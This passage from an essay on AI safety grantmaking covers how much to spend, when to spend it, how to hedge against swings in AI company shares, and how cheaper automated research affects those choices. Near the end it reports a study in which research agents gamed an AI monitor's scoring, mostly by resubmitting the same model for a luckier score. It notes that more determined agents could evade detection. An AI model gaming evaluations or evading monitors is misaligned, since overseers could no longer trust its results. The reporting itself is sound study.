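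GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse. According to titotal, GiveWell thinks its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem, and it separately multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Shrinking that estimate again would partly count the same doubt twice.

These objections make it hard to trust a single adjusted number, but they don't make the raw estimate more trustworthy, since using it unadjusted means giving it a weight of 1. A funder can still try several reasonable priors and see whether the ranking holds. If the same area ranks first under all of them, the exact prior doesn't matter. Otherwise, the funder's choice depends on the prior, which nobody has measured.

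### How much society should spend in total

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies both sensitivity methods to the total budget. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use for the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per capita, which is about $85,000.

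His model is of a typical person who can consume income now or spend some of it on lowering a one-time extinction risk. If x is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk each year, the remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. At the best level of x, another dollar is worth the same whether it goes to consumption or to risk reduction. Jones assumes that the risk comes after ten years, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He places no value on future generations.

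Under these assumptions, the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how this share changes when one input varies at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Values tried | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0.5%, 2% | 8.3%, 23.2% |
| Fraction of the risk that is removable | 50% | 20%, 80% | 5.9%, 20.8% |
| Fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 20%, 80% | 7.2%, 12.5% |
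| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million, $15 million | 8.3%, 20.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5, 20 | 16.9%, 10.2% |

Over these ranges, the size of the risk and the fraction of it that can be removed change the best share the most, by about 15 percentage points each. The best share falls if money achieves little, because it's better to consume it, and also if money achieves a lot, because society can remove most of the risk with less. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best share to 29.5%.

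None of the cases in the table falls below 5%, but the Monte Carlo results vary much more. Jones drew the inputs 10 million times from wide ranges, with the risk between 0% and 2% and the fraction of it that spending could remove between none and all. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of draws and zero in 33.1%, mainly where a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the best share was zero in only 12.8% of draws.

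A government has to set its budget without knowing which draw is accurate, so it needs one that does well on average across all of them. With the risk ten years away, Jones's ranges imply a best single share of about 12%. Spending nothing would be right in many draws, but the gains in the draws where spending works outweigh the waste in the others.

These results depend on ranges that Jones chose, and he had no data on what safety spending achieves. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. Even so, the conclusion that society should spend more holds under quite pessimistic assumptions. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 300 times what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. At Jones's baseline, spending that much every year for a decade would lower the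 risk by only about 335 microdooms. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that seven additional careers would lower it by about as much. Although these estimates of effectiveness differ enormously, both favour spending more in total.

### A stable total can hide an unstable split

A grantmaker can't use Jones's result to decide what to fund, because his model has only one kind of safety spending. The model combines the inputs that would distinguish interpretability from testing into φ and α.

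Suppose a funder models the benefit of spending on two areas as a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are in millions of dollars, and funds each area until its marginal return falls to a minimum, λ. The best amounts are a₁/λ and a₂/λ, so the total is (a₁ + a₂)/λ. If λ is 1 and the funder is confident that a₁ + a₂ is 100, it should spend $100 million in total. But if it can't tell whether the values are 80 and 20 or 20 and 80, it doesn't know which area should get $80 million, and better evidence about the sum wouldn't help it decide.

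Two governments might agree that testing deserves twice as much money as theory and still disagree a hundredfold about total funding, because one thinks catastrophe is a hundred times as likely. When an analyst calls a result robust, a funder should ask whether that applies to the total, the split between areas or the ranking of individual projects.

### Paying to learn an input

An uncertain input isn't necessarily worth studying. Its value of information is:

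(expected return if the funder learns the input and then chooses) − (expected return of the best choice now)

If the funder would make the same choice whatever it learned, the two terms are equal and the information has no value for that decision.

If the median arrival time of dangerous AI is equally likely to be 3 or 20 years, a funder choosing between the testing and theory projects without knowing which is right should choose theory, with an expected return of (0.47 + 2.27) ÷ 2 = 1.37 microdooms per $1 million. If it could find out first, it would choose testing for the short timeline and theory for the long one, for an average of (0.63 + 2.27) ÷ 2 = 1.45. Knowing the timeline therefore adds about 0.08 microdooms per $1 million. If returns stayed constant, a funder with $100 million could spend at most $5.4 million of it on finding out the timeline without ending up worse off.

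That value assumes a forecast that is always right. A forecast that was right 80% of the time, whether the timeline was short or long, would be worth nothing here, because theory would still have the higher expected return, 0.83 to 0.69, even after a forecast that dangerous AI was close. The forecast would have to leave the funder at least 89% confident in the short timeline to change the choice. Better timeline forecasts may be worth more to a funder deciding how fast to spend its capital.

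Learning the probability of catastrophe would not help this funder, since theory ranks first whether that probability is 1% or 50%. But it could change how a government setting the total budget spends hundreds of billions of dollars, because in Jones's model the best budget is zero if the risk is low enough.

Gan also finds that some inputs to a laboratory's compute rule matter more than others. In the cases he tested, a laboratory loses little by committing to fixed shares of compute before it knows how safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable. Learning whether it does is therefore worth more than learning other details, because the answer changes which shares are acceptable. Better evidence can also reduce the loss from guaranteeing safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises to limit both monthly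 risk and delay. If the regulator must plan for the least productive safety research with which its plan would still work, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If it knew that research was as productive as in his main scenario, it could choose a plan that reduced the loss to 4.1%.

A grantmaker can use the same calculation to decide which area to investigate. In the shrinkage example, Area B leads Area A by 1.8 to 1.4, but A still has about a 34% chance of actually being better. Learning A's true value before choosing would be worth 0.19 units, compared with only 0.05 for learning B's. The funder should therefore give the grant to B if it has to decide today, but investigate A first if it can do one more investigation.

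## Whether to spend now or later

A funder that knows which projects it prefers still has to decide how much of its capital to spend this year. Unspent money can grow, and later grants can draw on better evidence. But any money still unspent when dangerous AI arrives will not have helped make it safer.

### What a saved dollar is worth

Let r be the real return on investments over a year and h the chance that advanced AI arrives within that year. If safety spending is useless after that, a dollar kept for a year is worth this many dollars of spending today:

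(1 + r) × (1 − h)

With a 7% annual return (r), a dollar saved for a year is worth 0.96 times as much as a dollar spent now if the annual chance of advanced AI (h) is 10%, so a funder who expects that risk should spend now. If h is 3%, the saved dollar is worth 1.04 times as much, and the funder should wait. The two options are equal when h = r ÷ (1 + r), or about 6.5%. If h is the same every year, that means even odds of advanced AI within about ten years. The differences compound, so after ten years a saved dollar is worth 0.69 if h is 10% and 1.45 if h is 3%.

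Some people's views imply a much higher h. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from late 2026, Luisa Rodriguez argues that if AI research speeds up as some experts expect, humanity could reach a point of no return within 12–18 months. A 50% chance of that within 18 months would put h at 37%, and a fund would have to earn 59% a year after inflation to justify waiting.

Diminishing returns turn this all-or-nothing choice into a split. Take a $100 million fund that will spend everything over two years, where the benefit from each year's spending is its square root. The formula now applies only to the last dollar in each year. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts spent and B′ is the marginal return, the best split satisfies:

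B′(x₁) = (1 + r)(1 − h) × B′(x₂)

The funder should spend $54 million in the first year if h is 10%, and $50 million if it is 3%. The same change in h reversed the simple comparison, but here it shifts first-year spending by less than $4 million.

Research also takes time to become useful. If a project takes m years, a grant made today helps only if AI doesn't arrive within m years, and a grant made next year helps only if it doesn't arrive within m + 1. The relevant h is therefore the chance that AI arrives in year m + 1, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. Suppose the annual chance is 3% for the next five years and 10% afterwards. A funder should start an eight-year theory project now, but a two-year testing project can wait. If the chance is the same every year, the wait for results makes the project less valuable but doesn't affect when to start it.

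The formula also holds only if a dollar will buy the same benefit next year. AI tools could make research labour cheaper, which would be a reason to wait, but an influx of money from other donors would be a reason to spend sooner. If the marginal return is inversely proportional to the field's spending that year, and that spending grows by half, a saved dollar is worth 0.69 instead of 1.04.

Coefficient Giving is already acting on this reasoning in global health. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) says it is temporarily giving more because it expects billions of dollars from new philanthropists. It wants to bring forward cost-effective projects and help build organisations that can spend the later money well. It plans at least ten early grants of $200,000 to $10 million, and at least three larger ones of $10 million to $50 million or more.

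In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht sees a similar need to prepare in American AI policy. He expects newly rich AI employees to find only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington. They might then donate so much to those few that it provokes a political backlash, or they might hold off on giving. Early grants to a wider range of groups would give later donors more options.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

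*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) presents a fuller model of whether to spend now or later. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Under earlier estimates, philanthropists should spend just over 1% of their capital a year.

In the model, a single funder controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has set aside for AI risk, and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the degree of control the funder's side has over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or policy.

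Write M, R and I for the stocks of money, research and influence, and x and y for yearly spending on research and influence. A prime means the rate of change per year:

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^(a₁) × R^(b₁) − k₁R

I′ = c × y^(a₂) × I^(b₂) − k₂I

Money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. The exponent a measures how quickly returns to a year's spending diminish, b how much the existing stock helps produce more, and k how fast the stock loses its value. Cook's best guesses were:

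| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a year's spending (a) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Help from the existing stock (b) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Annual rate of loss (k) | 3% | 25% |

Influence loses half its value in under three years, because the companies a funder has built relationships with may fall behind their rivals. It also gets more expensive as more people compete for it. A dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and Cook assumed that figure would eventually fall to 2%.

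If research output scales with annual spending raised to the power of 0.3, doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. Spending $100 million in one year yields about 4 units of research, while spending $10 million a year for ten years yields about 20. The large gain from spreading spending out favours starting early, even though the model's capital initially grows by 20% a year, falling later to 8.5%.

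Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how easily research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very negative values the scarcer one limits preparedness. Cook chose 0.3 because he thought safety was mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody could solve in practice without influencing AI developers.

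If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This curve is S-shaped. Extra preparedness adds little to the chance of success at first, most around S₀, where that chance is 50%, and little again once success is nearly certain. The parameter l sets how steep the middle is. The article's main equation for Q leaves out the reciprocal, so it would give probabilities greater than 1, but a simplified version in the appendix has the correct form.

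The funder then maximises the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

The function p is the funder's AI timeline. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

To find the best spending schedule, Cook and Corlouer used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path over time. Let v_M be the amount that one more dollar would add to U, and v_R the amount that one more unit of research would add. While the funder is both saving and spending on research, the best schedule satisfies:

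v_M = v_R × a₁ × x^(a₁−1) × R^(b₁)

In other words, the last dollar spent on research is worth as much as a dollar saved. The same is true of the last dollar spent on influence, so this is the equal-marginal-return rule with saving as an extra option.

### How much faster to spend

The table gives the average share of capital spent each year in the model from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the improvement in U over spending a steady 4% a year. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

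| Median AGI date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (37.6%) | 30% (39.3%) | 35% (12.3%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18.4%) | 12% (14.9%) | 6–8% (5.9%) |
| 2050 | 15% (11.8%) | 10% (12.0%) | 5–9% (1.6%) |

Two cells have ranges because the article gives different numbers in different places. Even so, Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and sometimes as much as 35%. They calculated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time, based partly on Open Philanthropy's $80 million of spending on AI risk in 2021 and the at least $3 billion of its capital that they attributed to the cause. In most cases, about half of the recommended spending went to research and half to influence.

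A harder safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but for saving if AGI is decades away. In the second case, the fund is too small to reach the point where extra spending most improves the chance of success, so it needs to grow first. A funder with ten times the starting capital should spend a much larger share immediately.

The gains are relative, so raising the chance of success from 20% to 23% is a 15% gain. The article's summary puts the usual gain over a projection of existing spending at 15–50%, but six of the nine cases in the article's table are below 15%. It also describes the best schedule as generally 5–15% better than spending only what the fund earns. That is still a large gain. In a test of the starting budget, 10% more money raised U by 4.7% and 50% more raised it by 22%, so a 15% improvement in U from better timing is worth about as much as a third more money.

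Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is a known, short time away. If the funder can then spend 10% of its money over six months, U rises by 36%. With this option, the funder in the model also spends more before the alarm. The model leaves out false alarms, which could make a funder spend its reserve too early.

### What the model leaves out

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The numerical method can also miss the best schedule. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for, especially if AGI is far away. If universities and companies will do most of the work anyway, the timing of philanthropic spending matters less.

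The model also assumes that there is always another project to fund, with gradually falling returns. One reader doubted this, suggesting that funders might already be paying for everything worthwhile, or that much faster spending could do harm by creating a reputation for extravagance. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient, gave some support to the first point by reporting a shortage of projects as well as grantmakers. When his team looked for missed opportunities, it found surprisingly few excellent grants ready for funding. A low spending rate may therefore reflect a shortage of staff and projects more than a decision to save. If so, the remedy is to hire grantmakers and start organisations, because approving more of the existing proposals would lower the quality of the grants.

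In an alternative version, the funder has a stock of people, skills and trust that grows if left alone. The funder can draw on it for direct work that soon loses its value, such as adding safety features to current models. In this model, the best rate of use is 5–10% of the stock a year if the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, and no more than about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. Direct work peaks only after the most likely arrival date, because the stock grows faster than the probability of AGI declines. One reader found this so counterintuitive that he wondered if it counted against the model. The model at least shows that a funder can spend money quickly on training people while postponing some of the work those people will do.

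### Uncertain inputs and uncertain timelines

A month after Cook and Corlouer published their paper, Cook looked for spending policies that worked well across a wide range of inputs. He drew nearly all the inputs at random, including investment returns, so the fund could lose money. According to an addition to the paper, the best constant rate is 4–6% of the fund each year. If the rate can change once, in 2030, the best policy is to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards.

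These recommended rates are higher than the 3% spent in 2022 but far below most of the rates in the original table. A steady 4%, the poor benchmark in that table, falls within the best range here. This simulation allowed for spending after a warning, and Cook thought the recommended rates would probably have been higher without that option. He also called the results preliminary because he had used few samples.

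Cook then asked how much it would help a funder to learn when AGI will arrive. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, to a medium one, with a median of 2039. In an example from his main model, a funder who went from certainty in one timeline to certainty in the other, and changed its spending schedule to match, gained 20% or 35%, depending on the direction. The potential gains were greatest for funders already highly convinced of short timelines, especially those spending fast, because fast spending leaves them less capital if AGI comes later. Cook thought his results probably understated the gains from switching from the medium timeline to the short one. If the rest of the field is spending too slowly for a short timeline, the returns on that funder's extra spending diminish less quickly.

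These gains are calculated from the funder's new beliefs, so they depend on the change of mind being correct. Most real changes of mind are also smaller. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline has little effect on the best schedule, because a funder who gives the two timelines equal weight is already preparing for an early arrival. Equal weights give a median arrival date of 2030 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2026.

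### Dickens's slower schedule

In Michael Dickens's simpler model, the best spending rate also rises when timelines are shorter, but the rates are much lower. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If total research falls short of an unknown required amount when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Both the arrival date and the required amount follow log-normal distributions, so either could be far above its median.

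If the median date for AGI is 2050, the funder should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely within the next decade, then about 3% of capital a year as the median approaches. If the median is 100 years away, it should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If the median is only ten years away, it should spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't appeared. Cook and Corlouer's funder, with a median eight years away, spends 25–35%.

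Much of this gap comes from the value assigned to money left over after AGI arrives. Dickens gives the funder a benefit equal to the logarithm of any capital left once safe AGI exists, so spending on safety reduces that later benefit. In an earlier draft without it, the funder spent much more each decade and sometimes spent everything. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about success, so leftover money is worthless to it. A donor who also wants to fight poverty or help animals after AGI arrives should therefore spend on safety more slowly than Cook and Corlouer's table suggests.

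Dickens also assumes that a funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly. This makes waiting look safer than it is, since a real funder can't hire ten years' worth of researchers in one year. When he adapted the model to people instead of money, with a 20% annual return on recruiting and training, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050. That result depends mostly on the 20% return, and nobody has established that a field can keep growing at that rate for decades without running out of good recruits.

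### Trammell's criticisms

The economist Philip Trammell, who has modelled how patient philanthropists should spend, thought Cook and Corlouer's general approach was right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget and whose decisions don't affect anyone else's. A funder with only part of that budget must consider how others will respond. If it spends faster, another funder may save more, or an AI developer may do less safety work. The problem is then a game, and a game with this many details is very hard to solve. Trammell's own work treated the timing question as a simple game, which partly explained why he reached different conclusions.

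Cook agreed that this was a fair point. He had begun the project thinking about preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, a narrower kind of work with essentially one large funder. He accepted that assuming a single funder was less accurate for work on existential risk, but thought it was close enough because the funders shared a goal and probably didn't change laboratories' behaviour much. That guess about laboratories is hard to reconcile with the model's recommendation to spend about half the money on influencing them.

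Trammell also found errors that he thought made the numerical conclusions unreliable. One was that the relative value of spending before and after a fire alarm depends on the unit of money. The model raises research spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, to represent worse returns in a panic. If $100 million of spending is measured in millions, the results are 100^0.3 = 4.0 before the alarm and 100^0.05 = 1.3 after it. If the same amount is measured in billions, they are 0.1^0.3 = 0.5 and 0.1^0.05 = 0.9, which makes late spending look better than early spending.

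Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after an alarm, and that with amounts in millions the error didn't reverse the intended effect. To fix the error, he planned to use the same exponent in both periods and multiply the later returns by a constant. His simulation of uncertain inputs already used the same returns before and after the alarm. But he hadn't yet worked through Trammell's other corrections, and he wanted to update the model for lower funding and shorter timelines. Spending faster than 3% therefore has more support than any particular rate in the table.

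### When the money depends on AI companies

Cook and Corlouer, like Dickens, treat investment returns as unrelated to the arrival of AGI. That assumption is a poor fit when safety funders own a lot of AI stock. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that not only lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation but even Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Stan says independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

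Anthropic's first days on the stock market show how fast the value of that money can change. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and fell below their $83 offer price within days, amid a wider sell-off of technology stocks. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that they fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November before closing at $81.91. The co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, about $150 billion at the opening price and $102 billion at that low. The fall of about $48 billion from the opening price to the low is more than 40 times what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026.

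A correlation between r and h also changes the value of a saved dollar. Suppose h is 10% and AI shares return 7% on average, but double if advanced AI arrives. In the other 90% of cases, they must lose about 3% on average. If money is useless after AI arrives, only that 90% counts, and a saved dollar is worth 0.87 instead of the 0.96 it would be worth without the correlation. High returns help only if the shares rise early enough for the funder to sell them and for researchers to use the money.

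The case for keeping shares in AI companies is that they would often act as a hedge, an investment that pays most in the situation the funder is worried about. Investors may see rapid progress coming years before AI becomes dangerous. The shares would then rise, and safety funders would have more money when they needed it. In a crash, funders would have less money, but they might also have more time.

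Whether the hedge works depends on what other funders own. In the example below, rapid progress and a crash are equally likely, and a dollar of safety funding is three times as useful during rapid progress as during a crash if the field's total funding is the same in both.

| | Rapid progress | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| One fund's value if it holds AI shares | $180 million | $20 million |
| Its value if it holds cash | $100 million | $100 million |
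| Benefit per $1 million, other funders hold cash | 3 | 1 |
| Benefit per $1 million, other funders hold AI shares | 1 | 3 |

If the other funders hold cash, the fund should keep its shares, because they produce an expected 280 units of benefit and cash produces 200. If the others also hold AI shares, the field has nine times as much money under rapid progress as in a crash. If marginal returns are inversely proportional to the field's funding, a dollar is then worth three times as much in the crash as under rapid progress. The fund should sell in this case, because its shares produce an expected 120 units and cash still produces 200. A small funder in a field full of AI wealth therefore has a stronger reason to sell than it would have on its own.

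Chen asked how likely a crash is, meaning a fall of around 80% in the value or revenue of the leading laboratories within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth much less if one happened.

That is plausible if the crash happens because AI stops improving, but a laboratory's shares could fall for other reasons. Chen mentions that the government could shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's AI. The Straits Times points to competition from cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt. In either case, funders could lose most of their money while AI remained just as dangerous. Diversifying into other shares might not help much. Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole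 economy.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is the main precedent for losing a concentrated fortune. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away much of his wealth. In an article published weeks earlier, Cook and Corlouer had credited him with $17 billion of the $32.3 billion they counted across the effective altruism movement. Without his money, the 15% they assigned to AI risk would have been about $2.3 billion instead of $4.8 billion. In their model, halving the starting money reduces U from 0.317 to 0.219.

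FTX's charitable fund had given around $31 million to work on AI risk, by one estimate under 2% of the money it had for that purpose. Faster grants would have got more money to researchers before the collapse, but a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so that would not have been good for FTX's customers. Unlike an AI crash, a fall in cryptocurrency also doesn't make AI less dangerous, so funders lost money without gaining time. The Swedish business site Dagens PS notes in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* that Bankman-Fried had also been an early investor in Anthropic through FTX and its sister firm. That stake would have been an excellent hedge, but once its owner was bankrupt, it was no use to the charities he had promised to support.

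Lock-ups require many Anthropic employees to keep most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some insiders could sell sooner. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold shares worth over $280 million the day after the debut. In Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, published shortly before the listing, the philanthropy consultant Ben Morton Wright said he had seen no hard evidence of billions being committed to major problems.

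A fund that can sell its shares could sell just some of them to protect the grants it has promised. Suppose it has $1 billion in AI shares and has promised grantees $100 million a year for the next three years. If the shares fell 80%, the remaining $200 million wouldn't cover those grants. If the fund first moved $300 million into safe short-term bonds, it could pay every grant and still have $140 million in shares after the fall. It would give up some gains if AI companies kept growing, but researchers could accept three-year jobs without their salaries depending on Anthropic's share price.

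## How automated research changes the value of present work

The formula for a saved dollar assumes that research will cost the same next year. AI systems could make research much cheaper, which is a reason to wait. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported paying about $4 an hour to run an AI research agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. A funder who waits benefits from the lower price only if agents can do the work the funder wants and there is still time to use the results.

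### Adding productivity growth to the formula

Let g be the growth over one year in the amount of research a dollar buys. A dollar saved for a year is then worth this many dollars of spending today:

(1 + r) × (1 − h) × (1 + g)

As before, r is the real return on investments and h is the chance that advanced AI arrives within the year. If r is 7% and h is 10%, a saved dollar is worth 0.96 when g is zero and 1.16 when g is 20%. Waiting is better if g exceeds 3.8%. If h is 37%, which matches even odds of a point of no return within 18 months, g has to exceed 48% for waiting to be better.

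Cheaper research has less effect in the earlier example, where a fund with diminishing returns has two years to spend $100 million. Raising g from zero to 20% only lowers the best first-year spending from $54 million to $49 million. Even if a dollar bought ten times as much research in the second year, the fund should still spend about $10 million in the first.

If returns to research are logarithmic, cheaper research may not increase the good done by the next dollar. Suppose every funder's dollar buys twice as much research as before, and the new research outweighs everything done earlier. The field then has about twice as much research as it would have had at the old price, and each further unit is worth half as much, so the next dollar does no more good than it would have before. A funder therefore benefits most from cheaper research when other funders are buying little of it.

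Both g and h also tend to rise and fall together. In November 2026, the research group Forethought published Tom Davidson's argument that evidence for shorter timelines is also evidence for an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. If next year is equally likely to be fast (h = 20%, g = 40%) or slow (both zero), a saved dollar is worth 1.13 instead of 1.16.

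A funder should worry more about a year in which AI speeds up capability research but not safety research. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thinks this may be unavoidable. Developers can judge capability research by objective measures such as revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment research depends on fallible human judgement. A saved dollar would be worth only 0.86 if h rose to 20% while g stayed at zero.

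### Why waiting may gain less

Agents may do only part of a project, which limits how much they can reduce its cost. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a summary of that argument, says the AI population could grow 25-fold a year. Suppose agents can do work that makes up 80% of a project's cost, and that work becomes 25 times cheaper while the rest costs the same. The project then costs 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 25 = 0.23 of the original price, so a dollar buys 4.3 times as much research. Even if the agents' work were free, a dollar would buy only five times as much, because the other 20% of the cost would remain.

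Some work takes calendar time no matter how much is spent on it. Ajeya Cotra, who has led technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that a deep theoretical problem may need three or four insights, each building on the last. A hundred agents can look for the first insight in parallel, but none can make much progress on the second until one of them has found the first. Her other examples are stockpiles of protective equipment and treaties that governments need years to get used to. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* adds pilot factories and experiments that grow plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. If a project takes four years and dangerous AI is four years away, starting a year late loses the whole benefit, whatever the value of g.

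Early results can also make later research more productive. Suppose a funder has reserved $100 million for automated research. Spending $1 million of it today on a better way to test the results breaks even if it makes the remaining $99 million about 1% more productive. Part of the growth a patient funder hopes for may therefore depend on someone else spending now.

The funder may not be able to buy the best agents when it wants them. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close rivals when AI begins to automate much of AI research, so they will probably still sell access. But a company that pulls ahead could keep its best model for itself, or charge outsiders as much as the computing capacity would be worth for training its next model. Cotra suggests hedging against high prices by holding Nvidia shares, or by owning chips and renting them out until the funder needs them. A funder with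 its own chips would still have to persuade a company to let the latest model run on them.

The useful period could also be short. Cotra's plan needs at least six months to a year between AI transforming safety research and AI becoming uncontrollable. One round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process would take up most of that time. At Coefficient, she says, a junior employee usually proposes a grant and two to four layers of managers consider it, which would not suit an urgent decision to spend a billion dollars. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises the related danger that AI will automate science in general only after automating capability research, when much of the time for alignment work has gone.

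Finally, someone has to check what the agents produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, focuses on errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could leave developers confident in a dangerous model. It sets aside sabotage by AI and the case where everyone knows that nobody has found a solution. Careful checking reduces the danger from unnoticed errors but uses up much of the saving. At Anthropic's prices, eight hours of work costs $1,200 from a person and $32 from an agent. If a person then spends two hours checking the agent's work, the total rises to $332, and the saving falls from a factor of nearly 40 to less than four.

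### Problems that a benchmark can score

The best evidence for rapid growth in g is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the Anthropic study that reported those prices. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs) and harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Public benchmarks already existed for all ten, so the agents could measure their progress without waiting for human judgment.

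For each failure, four agents reviewed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks:

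share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark does not improve. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour. But the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. When the team tested which parts of the system mattered for reducing sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23–29% of the gap to a perfect score.

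For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which Chen and colleagues then tested. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. If all five agents ran for those 6.4 hours, they cost about $130, excluding chips and monitoring, while one human idea cost up to $1,200.

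Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it subject to the optimizer's curse. If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high by chance. The score on the unseen benchmark is less exposed to this bias, since the agents weren't trying to raise it. The participants may also have been weaker than the best researchers at leading laboratories.

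In another test, the team gave 30 new groups of agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. This suggests that paying experienced people to propose methods adds little once good benchmarks exist, but somebody still has to choose and build the benchmarks.

The team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, so these scores don't show that the two models were almost equally safe overall.

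A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that agents more determined to maximise their scores could be harder to catch. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks. Studying failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days would require much longer experiments, which would slow the agents down. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing what its models can do, but the team published its code and benchmarks for others to test.

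### Open research questions

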